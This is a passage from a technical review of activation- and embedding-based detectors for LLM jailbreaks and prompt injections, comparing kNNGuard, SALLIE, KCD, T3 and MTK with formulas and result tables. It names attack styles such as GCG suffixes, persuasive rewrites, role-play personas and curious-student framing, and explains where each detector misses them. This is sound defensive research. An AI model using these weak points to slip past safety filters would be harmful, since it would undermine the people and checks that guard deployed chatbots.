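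### kNNGuard step by step

kNNGuard has a small bank, so it is easy to follow the whole calculation. Ronchetti restates it in full with the original settings.

The bank holds 50 allowed prompts and 50 forbidden ones. The detector precedes each prompt with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) telling the backbone to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and forbidden ones as off-topic. The last-token activation therefore comes from a model already working on that classification, which probably helps a good deal. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe the system prompt as optional.

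The backbone processes each of the 100 prompts once, and the detector saves the last-token activation at 9 layers spaced evenly through the model, for a total of 900 vectors. It then standardises them. At each layer $\ell$ it computes the mean $\mu^{(\ell)}$ and standard deviation $\sigma^{(\ell)}$ of every dimension over the 100 bank prompts, and replaces each activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ with

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{h_i^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}}{\sigma^{(\ell)}}$$

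Without this step, a few dimensions with very large values could dominate the cosine. The detector also scales every vector to length 1.

The detector runs a new prompt through the same backbone with the same system prompt, then standardises its activations using the bank's means and standard deviations. At each layer, a distance-weighted vote of the 13 stored prompts nearest by cosine distance gives a layer score $s_\ell(x)$.

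The distance weights may not matter much in practice. On a benchmark of true and made-up answers, Ronchetti measured an average cosine distance of about 0.7 to the 13 neighbours, even for prompts as short as those in the bank. A neighbour at 0.65 gets only 15% more weight than one at 0.75.

Next, the detector combines the 9 layer scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. It measures separation with the Fisher ratio, which is the squared distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes:

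$$J_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_1^{(\ell)} - \mu_0^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}{W_\ell}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_{m} e^{J_m}}, \qquad s_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, s_\ell(x)$$

Here $\mu_1^{(\ell)}$ and $\mu_0^{(\ell)}$ are the mean vectors of the forbidden and allowed prompts after standardising, and $W_\ell$ is the sum of the two classes' average squared distances from their own means.

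How much do these weights differ from a plain average? Standardising gives every dimension a variance of 1, so with classes of equal size $J_\ell$ depends only on $f$, the fraction of the total variance that comes from the gap between the class means:

$$J = \frac{2f}{1-f}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.20 at one layer and 0.05 at the other eight. Then $J$ is 0.50 at the good layer and 0.11 at the others. The good layer gets a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.11 in a plain average. One layer would have to be far better than the rest to dominate the score.

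Finally, kNNGuard runs a similar vote on sentence embeddings, using a small embedding model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) and no system prompt. This gives a score $s_{\text{emb}}(x)$. The detector treats the distance of a score from 0.5 as its confidence, so $c_{\text{act}} = |s_{\text{act}} - 0.5|$ and $c_{\text{emb}} = |s_{\text{emb}} - 0.5|$. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, it uses the more confident score alone. Otherwise it blends them:

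$$s(x) = \frac{c_{\text{act}}\, s_{\text{act}}(x) + c_{\text{emb}}\, s_{\text{emb}}(x)}{c_{\text{act}} + c_{\text{emb}}}$$

If a prompt has an activation score of 0.90 and an embedding score of 0.35, the confidences are 0.40 and 0.15, so the final score is the more confident activation score, 0.90. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.25, the confidences are 0.20 and 0.25. These are close enough that the detector blends the two scores, which gives 0.45.

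A confident vote can be inaccurate, because votes can be lopsided even on a task where the vectors carry no useful information. Ronchetti saw this on the made-up answers, where embeddings did no better than chance. Once he compared the activations with a better-matched bank, adding the embedding score made the detector worse.

### How well kNNGuard does

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard on six kinds of input. Code instructions, code outputs and medical prompts are topical tests, where the task is to keep a coding or medical assistant on its subject. The other three cover security, namely general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers compared kNNGuard with two guard models that Nvidia fine-tuned for the purpose.

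| Guardrail | Average F1 | False positive rate plus miss rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | about 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

They scored each Nvidia model only on the domains it was built for, so the rows cover different tests, and they warn that the results are not fully comparable.

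kNNGuard's F1 also varied widely across the six domains around its average of 87.4%. It scored 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, so the three security domains must average about 77%. Abdelfattah and colleagues give no separate F1 for jailbreaks in their summary of the results, so the score for jailbreaks could be somewhat higher or lower than that.

For context, a filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of 67% when half the prompts are attacks.

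The error rates can be split in the same way. On the topical domains the false positive rate was at most 0.9%, and the high F1 scores imply miss rates of at most 9% on the medical prompts and under 2% on the others. Nearly all of the error must therefore come from the security domains, where the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to between 48% and 53% on average, compared with 100% for random guessing. A sum of 50% could mean that the detector flags 10% of ordinary prompts and misses 40% of attacks, or the reverse, which would make it very different to use.

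Still, Abdelfattah and colleagues report that the rival guardrails tended to do well on one type of error and badly on the other in these domains, while kNNGuard was more even. That is a good result for 100 labelled examples and no training, though a much weaker one for stopping jailbreaks than 87.4% suggests.

Ronchetti independently tested kNNGuard on Aegis 2.0 with two newer backbones of about 4 billion parameters each. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the full detector had an AUROC of 0.810 with one backbone and 0.746 with the other, and it did worse on longer prompts. Using the activations without the embedding score lowered the AUROCs to 0.777 and 0.706.

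So on ordinary content safety the embeddings added something that the activations lacked, which counts against the claim that activations are simply better. But on made-up answers, where the detector had to judge whether an answer agreed with a passage, activations had an AUROC above 0.99 on short inputs while embeddings were at chance. Activations seem to have a big advantage when the label depends on how the parts of a text relate to each other, and little or none when the topic alone reveals the label. A jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside a harmless story is more like the made-up answers, but a crude one may not be.

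### SALLIE: a large bank and a plain vote

Azov and colleagues keep the labelled bank and the activations but drop the system prompt, the distance weights, the layer weights and the embedding score. Their detector, SALLIE, compresses each activation with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the stored vectors vary most. (On some settings it skips this.) It takes the plain vote $s_{\text{vote}}^{(\ell)}(x)$ at every layer in a chosen range $\mathcal{L}$ and averages the results with equal weight:

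$$\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} s_{\text{vote}}^{(\ell)}(x)$$

For text with the Phi-3.5 backbone, a small vision-language model from Microsoft, 5 neighbours, 512 components and the first 16 of the 32 layers worked best on the validation data. The detector therefore counts 80 votes, and the threshold of 0.65 means that about 52 of them must come from attacks. Averaging over layers gives a finer score than a plain vote, since 80 votes allow 81 possible scores and 5 votes allow only 6.

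The bank holds about 45,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 malicious ones, but only 1,684 examples, under 3% of the bank, are text jailbreaks. Of the other malicious examples, about 8,000 are images and 10,000 are text prompt injections.

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on text with 600 prompt injections, 600 ordinary prompts and 313 jailbreaks. The prompt injections and ordinary prompts are not in the bank, but they come from the same collection as 20,000 of its examples. This should make the test easier, especially for avoiding false alarms, because the bank holds 10,000 ordinary prompts of the same kinds.

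The 313 jailbreaks come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark built on a list of 313 harmful questions, so they are probably the bare questions with no jailbreak wrapped around them. SALLIE with Phi-3.5 missed 39% of them and 32% of the prompt injections, and it flagged 3 of the 600 ordinary prompts. The results varied a good deal with the backbone.

When Azov and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, text attacks overlapped with ordinary text much more than image attacks did with ordinary images. A two-dimensional plot loses most of the information, but the overlap is consistent with the high miss rates on text.

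### K-nearest Contrastive Detection: a learned projection

Hua and colleagues think raw activations are poorly suited to measuring distance. An activation can have 4,096 dimensions, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and distances in so many dimensions become unreliable when there are few examples. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) therefore trains a small network to reshape the activations before comparing them.

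They first choose a layer, using pairs of prompts that are almost identical in wording, one harmless and one malicious, like the two about sniping. At each layer they measure the separation between the two classes in three ways. The middle layers separate the classes best, for instance layers 14 to 16 in the version of LLaVA they tested.

They then train a three-layer network $g$ to turn the last-token activation at the chosen layer into 256 numbers. The training objective has two parts. One pulls together examples from the same dataset and pushes apart examples from different datasets until they are a margin $m_1$ away from each other:

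$$L_{\text{dataset}} = \sum_{\text{same dataset}} \lVert g(x_i) - g(x_j) \rVert + \sum_{\text{different datasets}} \max\big(0,\; m_1 - \lVert g(x_i) - g(x_j) \rVert\big)$$

The other pushes the centre of the ordinary examples away from the centre of the attacks, up to a margin $m_2$:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; m_2 - \lVert \mu_{\text{ord}} - \mu_{\text{att}} \rVert\big)$$

The separation term gets about five times the weight of the dataset term. Hua and colleagues found that setting either weight to zero made the detector clearly worse, and that the learned projection worked better than either raw activations or principal component analysis.

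Because every training dataset is either all harmless or all malicious, the dataset term could lead the network to recognise the style of a dataset instead of the intent of a prompt. Hua and colleagues guard against this by testing on datasets and a type of attack that they leave out of training.

After scaling the projected vectors to length 1, KCD computes the contrastive score. If $z$ is the vector of the new prompt, and $z^{\text{ord}}_{(k)}$ and $z^{\text{att}}_{(k)}$ are its $k$-th nearest ordinary prompt and $k$-th nearest attack, the score is

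$$s_{\text{KCD}}(x) = \lVert z - z^{\text{ord}}_{(k)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{att}}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the distance that a benign-only detector uses, and subtracting the distance to the attacks corrects for prompts that are merely unusual. For example, an odd but harmless prompt might be 0.9 from its $k$-th nearest ordinary prompt and 1.2 from its $k$-th nearest attack. A benign-only detector with a cut-off below 0.9 would flag it, but its contrastive score is −0.3, which puts it on the ordinary side. A jailbreak that is also 0.9 from the ordinary prompts but only 0.4 from the attacks scores +0.5.

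Hua and colleagues set $k$ to 50 so that a few mislabelled or odd entries can't decide the outcome. If the bank holds equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, the score is above zero exactly when the density estimate given earlier is higher for attacks than for ordinary prompts at $x$.

KCD requires training, which makes its results unstable. Over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, KCD on layer 16 of LLaVA on average caught 94.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.1% of ordinary inputs. The false positive rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and the lowest in any run was 1.7%.

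Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to fitting a network with about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples, and expect it to shrink with more data. They also suggest that a defender could tighten the threshold and still have high recall, because the AUROC is close to 0.99. But the MTK results showed that an AUROC that high does not imply high recall at a tight threshold.

### Why the higher F1 belongs to the less usable detector

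Azov and colleagues ran KCD and SALLIE on the same activations, with the same bank and test set. On text with Phi-3.5, KCD had an F1 of 0.88 and SALLIE had 0.79. But KCD wrongly flagged 32% of ordinary prompts, against 0.5% for SALLIE. KCD's rate is too high for a chatbot filter.

The test set has 913 attacks and 600 ordinary prompts, so a high false positive rate lowers F1 far less than it would in real traffic. PIShield, another baseline, flagged every ordinary text prompt and still had an F1 of 0.75. The last column of the table gives the F1 each detector would have with the same error rates if only 1% of prompts were attacks.

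| Detector | Attacks caught, of 913 | Ordinary prompts flagged, of 600 | F1 on the test set | F1 with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCD, average of three runs | about 860 | about 192 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| SALLIE | 600 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Flag everything | 913 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

With these error rates, KCD has the higher F1 only if more than about 42% of prompts are attacks. SALLIE's false positive rate is estimated from only three false alarms, so the actual rate on this kind of traffic could be as high as 1.5%. Even at that rate, its F1 would be about 0.42 if 1% of prompts were attacks.

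Abdelfattah and colleagues add the false positive rate to the miss rate, but that doesn't help much either. The sum is 0.35 for SALLIE and 0.38 for KCD, which makes them look nearly the same.

None of this shows that SALLIE separates attacks from ordinary prompts better than KCD. KCD catches far more attacks, and with a stricter threshold it might still catch more than SALLIE at the same false positive rate. Azov and colleagues do not report recall at matched false positive rates. They chose both thresholds by the same rule, allowing at most 0.1% false positives on validation data. But the ordinary text in that data was almost entirely exam questions, and KCD's threshold did not keep false positives that low on the test prompts.

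The KCD average also covers three quite different runs. One flagged 347 of the 600 ordinary prompts, so the other two flagged about 19% on average. With Gemma-3 as the backbone, KCD's F1 on text was 0.94, 0.95 or 0.32, depending on the random seed. Azov and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since they built SALLIE and set up KCD themselves. But they trained KCD's projection on several times more data than Hua and colleagues did, and the results were still unstable, which counts against the idea that more data would fix this.

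On text, both detectors did worse than a much simpler method, which is to ask another model whether each prompt is an attack. Azov and colleagues tried this with two small commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The models had F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97, and neither raised a false alarm on the ordinary text prompts. GPT-4.1-Mini missed 7% of the harmful questions and 1% of the prompt injections. This method adds a call to another model for every prompt, and it sends users' text to an outside company unless the defender runs that model in-house. SALLIE needs one pass through its backbone and a search of the bank. With Phi-3.5, these steps together took about 0.7 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt, and the search took more than half of that time.

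## The case for storing no jailbreaks at all

The detectors described so far store known attacks or harmful prompts, and they do worst on attacks unlike the ones they store. Ganguly and colleagues think any list of attacks will have this problem, because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the list doesn't cover, while the defender has to keep finding and adding new kinds. They propose storing ordinary prompts instead and flagging whatever doesn't fit. In their view, the defender can describe ordinary use in advance, because people will keep asking for recipes, summaries and help with code even as attacks change.

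The argument also depends on jailbreaks looking unusual. Ganguly and colleagues say they must, since a prompt has to depart from normal language patterns to exploit a weakness in the model. Their slides reduce the detector's job to one question: "Does this still look like typical safe usage?"

They support this with geometry. In a space with many dimensions, almost all points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution lie at about the same distance from its centre. The embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, followed this pattern closely. Distance from the centre was still a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.733 for telling 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Correcting for how much the safe texts vary in each direction raised the AUROC to 0.944.

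### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

The detector T3 (Trust The Typical) has a bank of about 40,000 safe prompts. It uses three embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) to turn a prompt into vectors, and with each model it computes four measures of how close the prompt is to the bank.

Let $X$ be the bank, with $m$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and let $Y$ be the $n$ new prompts that the detector scores together. Let $B_k(z; Z)$ be the ball around $z$ that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the set $Z$. For a new prompt $y$, with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the measures are

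$$\text{precision}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,y \in B_k(x_i; X) \text{ for some } i\,\big]$$

$$\text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y \in B_k(x_i; X)\,\big]$$

$$\text{recall}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\,x_i \in B_k(y; Y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{coverage}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,x_i \in B_k(y; Y) \text{ for some } i\,\big]$$

Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside the ball around at least one safe prompt, and density reflects how many such balls it falls into. The other two measures use a ball around the new prompt, whose size depends on the other new prompts. Recall is the share of the bank inside that ball, and coverage is 1 if the ball contains any prompt from the bank. This precision and recall are unrelated to the error rates of the same names, so the rest of this section uses the terms neighbourhood precision and neighbourhood recall.

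Four measures from each of three embedding models give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 then fits a density model to the numbers for safe prompts, without using any harmful prompts. It gets these numbers by splitting its bank of safe prompts in half and measuring one half against the other. The density model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe values as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of them. T3 treats a new prompt as suspicious if its 12 numbers are unlikely under the model.

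### Results on jailbreak benchmarks

Ganguly and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95. They define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged at 95% recall, but their figures don't fit that definition. In a test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's FPR95 is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 and doesn't match any whole number of prompts out of 1,500. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, it is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. The reported FPR95 must therefore be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts through, as in the image work of Sun and colleagues.

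This makes the results more useful, because subtracting FPR95 from 100% gives the recall at a 5% false positive rate. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then this recall. The table compares T3 with a plain nearest-neighbour baseline from the paper's appendix, which scores each prompt by its embedding's distance to the safe bank.

| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Plain nearest neighbour |
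|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968, 84% | 0.958, 83% | 0.425, 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759, 46% | 0.862, 55% | 0.672, 4% |
| HarmBench | 0.758, 33% | 0.810, 42% | 0.560, 5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828, 41% | 0.759, 32% | 0.379, 0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728, 22% | 0.608, 12% | 0.221, 0% |
| XSTest | 0.679, 19% | 0.580, 12% | 0.450, 0% |

T3 does well on AdvBench, but it catches only about 40% of harmful prompts on average over the six benchmarks. On HarmBench, a version of Llama Guard 3 that gives graded scores caught 64% at the same false positive rate. The benchmarks also mostly test bare harmful requests. For example, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct consist of plainly worded requests, and Zhang and colleagues use both as examples of harmful prompts that are not jailbreaks.

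Results were better on WildGuardMix, which does include adversarial prompts, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 and a recall of 62% to 63% on the human-labelled part. But Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt there as harmful, even when the request was harmless, so some of the detections included in that recall may be ones a user would call false alarms.

The plain baseline is the detector closest to the distance rule $s_{\text{far}}$, and it scored below chance on four of the six benchmarks. Its AUROC of 0.221 on BeaverTails means that a randomly chosen harmful prompt is closer to the safe bank than a randomly chosen safe one 78% of the time. Harmful prompts are therefore not always far from ordinary ones in embedding space. A likely reason for the low AUROC is that harmful requests are often short and direct, like thousands of the instructions in the bank, while the held-out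 safe prompts include long or eccentric ones.

T3 did better on tests that don't involve jailbreaks. The version with the SVM had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that break rules specific to coding, education or human resources, and at least 0.96 on six benchmarks of hate speech and toxic comments. The plain baseline also did better on those six, at 0.77 to 0.84. Comments and social media posts differ from instructions in both genre and content, so a detector of unusual text has more differences to detect.

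### A lone attack in ordinary traffic

Two of T3's measures, neighbourhood recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts it scores at the same time, and this matters a good deal for a real filter. In a benchmark, T3 scores hundreds of harmful prompts from one dataset together. Each has close neighbours among the others, so the ball around it is small and may contain nothing from the safe bank. Both measures are then zero, and T3 flags the prompt.

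Now suppose $y$ is the only attack in a batch of $n$ prompts. Take one prompt from the bank and the $n-1$ other prompts in the batch. All $n$ are ordinary, so if we rank them by distance from $y$, the bank prompt is equally likely to come in any position. It lies inside the ball if it is among the $k$ closest, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{recall}(y)\big] = \frac{k}{n}$$

Ganguly and colleagues prove this result for an ordinary $y$, but the proof does not depend on $y$ being ordinary, so it also holds for a jailbreak that is far from every safe prompt. The ball around that jailbreak expands until it contains $k$ ordinary prompts from the batch, and by then it also contains the usual number of prompts from the bank. The same argument applies to coverage. Neither measure therefore provides any information about a lone attack, and T3 has to rely on neighbourhood precision and density.

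Those two measures are much weaker by themselves. Ganguly and colleagues tested them separately on four sets of toxic or unsafe text, where they missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate. The full set of four measures missed less than 2%. No such comparison exists for jailbreaks, but T3 would presumably do worse on isolated jailbreaks than the table suggests.

The formula also shows that the normal value of neighbourhood recall changes with batch size, so a density model fitted with one batch size may not suit another. When Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for serving language models, it scored text in batches of 32 requests and added 1.5% to 6% to the running time. They did not report how many attacks T3 caught in that setting.

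### Ranks instead of distances

MTK, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, also stores no jailbreaks, but its bank combines 800 ordinary prompts with 800 plainly harmful ones, such as direct questions about committing crimes. The harmful prompts come from public lists and should go out of date more slowly than jailbreak templates, because attackers change how they disguise a request more often than the request itself.

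The idea behind MTK is that a jailbreak consists of a harmful request and a wrapper that gets the model to comply. Zhang and colleagues expect the jailbreak's activation to lie near those of harmful prompts in some layers, where the request dominates, and to shift towards those of ordinary prompts in later layers, as the model moves towards answering. An ordinary prompt's activation should stay near those of other ordinary prompts in every layer. In their plots of AutoDAN attacks, the activations were pulled most strongly towards harmful prompts at around layers 16 to 20 and began to shift back after about layer 22.

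At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 stored prompts, which the paper calls anchors, by their distance from the new prompt's last-token activation. It then finds the positions of the $k$ nearest ordinary anchors in that list and averages them. If $m_j$ harmful anchors come before the $j$-th nearest ordinary one, its position is $j + m_j$, so the average at layer $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(j + m_j) = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

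Tehabsim and colleagues write the formula in the second form, which shows that only the order of the anchors matters, so doubling every anchor's distance would change nothing. With the default $k = 10$, the rank is 5.5 when the ten closest anchors are all ordinary and 805.5 when all 800 harmful anchors are closer than any ordinary one.

Here is an invented example with $k = 3$, where the lowest possible rank is 2. The letters list the closest anchors in order, up to the third O. O means ordinary and H means harmful.

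| Layer | Ordinary prompt | Rank | Jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | O O H O | 2.33 | H O O H O | 3.33 |
| 12 | O O O | 2.00 | H H O H O O | 4.67 |
| 18 | O O O | 2.00 | H H H O H O O | 5.67 |
| 24 | O O H O | 2.33 | H O O O | 3.00 |
| 30 | O O O | 2.00 | O O H O | 2.33 |

At layer 18, the ordinary anchors nearest the jailbreak rank 4th, 6th and 7th, an average of 5.67. By layer 30 the average has fallen to 2.33, which the ordinary prompt also has at two layers. A detector that used only layer 30 would probably miss the jailbreak, but the jailbreak's full sequence (3.33, 4.67, 5.67, 3.00, 2.33) differs clearly from the ordinary prompt's (2.33, 2.00, 2.00, 2.33, 2.00).

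MTK scores how abnormal a sequence is with an isolation forest fitted only to sequences from ordinary prompts. Each tree picks a layer at random, cuts the range of ranks at a random point, and repeats this on the pieces. Sequences with extreme values take fewer cuts to separate from the rest, so sequences that need fewer cuts, on average over 500 trees, get higher scores. The choice of outlier detector matters more than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Over three attacks on Llama-2, the isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.878 for a one-class SVM and 0.814 for a method based on principal component analysis.

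### How well MTK does

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks and four backbones. The ordinary class was harmless prompts from ToxicChat and from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse because they sound alarming. PAP in the table stands for persuasive adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests rewritten with persuasion techniques.

| Backbone | Mean AUROC, ten attacks | Lowest for any attack | PAP | Mean AUROC of best rival |
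|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.944 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.848 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

MTK had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of backbone and attack. Perhaps more impressively, its AUROC never fell below 0.835, while some other detectors scored above 0.9 on one attack and below 0.1 on another.

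The comparison leaves out detectors that need jailbreaks for calibration, such as JBShield, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare methods that work under the same conditions. That is reasonable, but it means the results don't show how much recall a defender gives up by not storing jailbreaks. One of the ten attacks, SAA, which pairs a template with a tuned suffix, is also a narrower test than it looks. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that its released prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the suffix.

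In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly prompts. MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. SelfDefend, which uses GPT-3.5 to check each prompt, caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts.

The 95% is for one attack, GCG, and recall falls at stricter thresholds. In another table, MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks at 5% false positives, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. GCG is also a favourable case, since at 1% false positives MTK's mean recall was far lower over the twelve attack families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3.

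### Does a jailbreak have to look unusual?

GCG's odd-looking suffixes fit the premise well, but fluent attacks are a better test of it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. These were written as ordinary prose and used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. One defence they tested, a perplexity filter, flags text that a language model predicts poorly. It flagged no attacks in 3,000 records.

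This result is weaker evidence against benign-only banks than it may seem. Pratap and colleagues define these attacks partly by their normal perplexity, so a perplexity filter was almost bound to fail. A prompt can also be easy to predict word by word but unusual in meaning. For example, a request for a chatbot to play a scientist without safety filters can be fluent, but few people make it.

The PAP results are more relevant, because MTK compares activations rather than the surface of the text. Its AUROC on persuasive prompts was 0.891 to 0.944. PAP was the hardest of the ten attacks to detect on Llama-3 and the second hardest on Vicuna, but MTK still ranked most persuasive prompts above most ordinary ones. So persuasive attacks can be detected in the activations of these four models, though AUROC doesn't measure how many MTK would catch at a strict threshold.

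Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on HILL, an attack that rewrites a harmful request as a question from a curious student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed 2 of the 46 attacks at a 5% false positive rate. They take this as evidence that even attacks designed to resemble safe questions can be told apart from them.

This test used only 46 attacks, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. The larger problem is that the ordinary prompts all came from Dolly, as did the 1,250 prompts in the bank, so T3 may have learned to tell Dolly from everything else. The test also didn't include chemistry questions from real students. If T3 flagged those too, it would be detecting the topic or the style of the attack, not its intent. T3 also did much worse on the blunter requests in HarmBench, which is hard to explain if harmful intent is what makes a prompt atypical.

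No choice of bank can help when a chemistry student and a poisoner send exactly the same sentence, because any detector that reads only the prompt must give both the same score. Harmful and ordinary prompts may also overlap when their wording differs slightly. Suppose that, in some region of the embedding space, harmful prompts are twice as dense as ordinary ones, and that T3 scores a batch of harmful prompts as large as its bank. Coverage is zero only if the $k$ prompts closest to $y$, among the bank and the batch together, all come from the batch. With $k = 5$, this happens for about $(2/3)^5 = 13\%$ of the harmful prompts in that region, so coverage would miss the other 87%. It also happens for about $(1/2)^5 = 3\%$ of ordinary prompts scored in the same way.

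Ganguly and colleagues prove that their measures can distinguish a safe population from a harmful one, even when the two occupy the same region. But the proof concerns averages over many prompts, and a filter has to decide about one prompt at a time. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about MTK. They list as an assumption that jailbreaks follow distinctive paths through the layers, and accept that a future attack might stay among ordinary prompts in every layer and still get a harmful answer.

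### Deciding what counts as ordinary

A defender who stores no jailbreaks still has to choose which harmless prompts to store. MTK's 800 ordinary anchors include 200 alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and the alarming prompts used to test it come from the same collection. This may explain why MTK flagged a smaller share of the alarming test prompts (2%) than of the routine Dolly prompts (5%).

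Zhang and colleagues argue that the anchors are not the reason for MTK's advantage. They added the same number of OR-Bench prompts to the training data of the other detectors, which usually lowered both their false positive rates and their recall. SaP, for example, flagged 1% of alarming prompts instead of 3%, but its recall fell from 73% to 41%. Their comparison doesn't include the natural counterpart to this test, which is MTK without its 200 alarming anchors.

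They also kept only the OR-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse. They reason that a detector reading the model's activations could hardly treat a prompt as harmless if the model itself treats it as harmful. This is a fair way to measure the harm the filter adds, because a user whose question the model would refuse anyway loses little when the filter blocks it. But the 2% applies only to alarming prompts that the model does not refuse.

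T3 needed a different bank for its own test on OR-Bench, so Ganguly and colleagues replaced the general instructions with 3,500 harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse. With that bank, T3 caught 75% to 78% of 600 toxic prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 85% for Llama Guard 3. A working chatbot gets both routine questions and harmless ones that sound alarming, so its bank would have to cover both, but there are no results for a mixed bank.

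The bank can also contain text that should have been left out. In hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired answers from a model, people chose the better answer in each pair. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and T3 did no better than chance. They blame the dataset, because many of the "safe" answers contain toxic text such as lists of profanities, and conclude that T3 works only with a properly curated safe set. Yet according to the paper's appendix, hh-rlhf supplied a quarter of T3's own 40,000 safe prompts, although the main text names only the other three sources.

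The most serious problem for the benign-only view is that ordinary use is much broader than any curated set of instructions. That is why MTK, with its threshold set on Dolly, wrongly flagged so many ToxicChat prompts in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. With the Llama-2 backbone, it also flagged 20.0% of prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. MTK's mean recall at that threshold was 96.5%, but a chatbot that blocked a fifth of its users' questions would be of little use. The defender can set the threshold on real traffic instead, but with Llama-3 that reduced mean recall from 93.3% to 74.2%.

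The harmful anchors need curating too. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of them with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, which amounts to adding a few jailbreaks to the bank, and adjusted the threshold to keep the false positive rate the same. They found that this change can improve detection of one family of attacks but worsen detection of others.

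## How much a larger bank helps

The largest bank among these detectors holds about 650 times as many prompts as the smallest.

| Detector | Stored prompts | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 100 | 50 allowed, 50 forbidden |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) | 1,600 | 800 ordinary, 800 plainly harmful |
| GuardrailAgent | about 2,400 | jailbreaks |
| Filter of Alanova and colleagues | 13,811 | attacks |
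| Trust The Typical (T3) | about 40,000 | ordinary prompts |
| SALLIE | about 65,000 | 45,000 ordinary and 20,000 malicious, including images |

The time it takes to build a bank doesn't explain the gap. Abdelfattah and colleagues built kNNGuard's recommended 100-prompt bank in 7.95 seconds and a bank of 13,854 prompts in 6.89 minutes. At the larger bank's rate of about 30 milliseconds per prompt, 65,000 prompts would take about half an hour. Labels are harder to get. One person could write and check 100 prompts for a new subject in a day, but a bank of tens of thousands has to come from public datasets, along with any errors they contain.

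The bank size needed also depends on the scoring rule. Under the highest-similarity rule, a single match is enough to flag a prompt, so the defender wants a copy of every known attack. A benign-only bank has to cover everything that users might reasonably ask. kNNGuard's vote uses 13 of its 100 prompts at each layer, so it mostly measures whether a prompt is closer to the stored attacks or the benign prompts. A family of attacks unlike the others would need to supply about seven of those 13 neighbours to win the vote, so 50 stored attacks have room for about seven such families. With the Phi-3.5 backbone, SALLIE's vote on text depends on a much smaller neighbourhood, the 5 closest prompts out of 65,000.

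### Adding attacks to an attack-only bank

Alanova and colleagues tested their filter with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its bank, on prompts from the same dataset as the bank. The table gives the results for English and for the Arabic version produced by M2M100, an open translation model.

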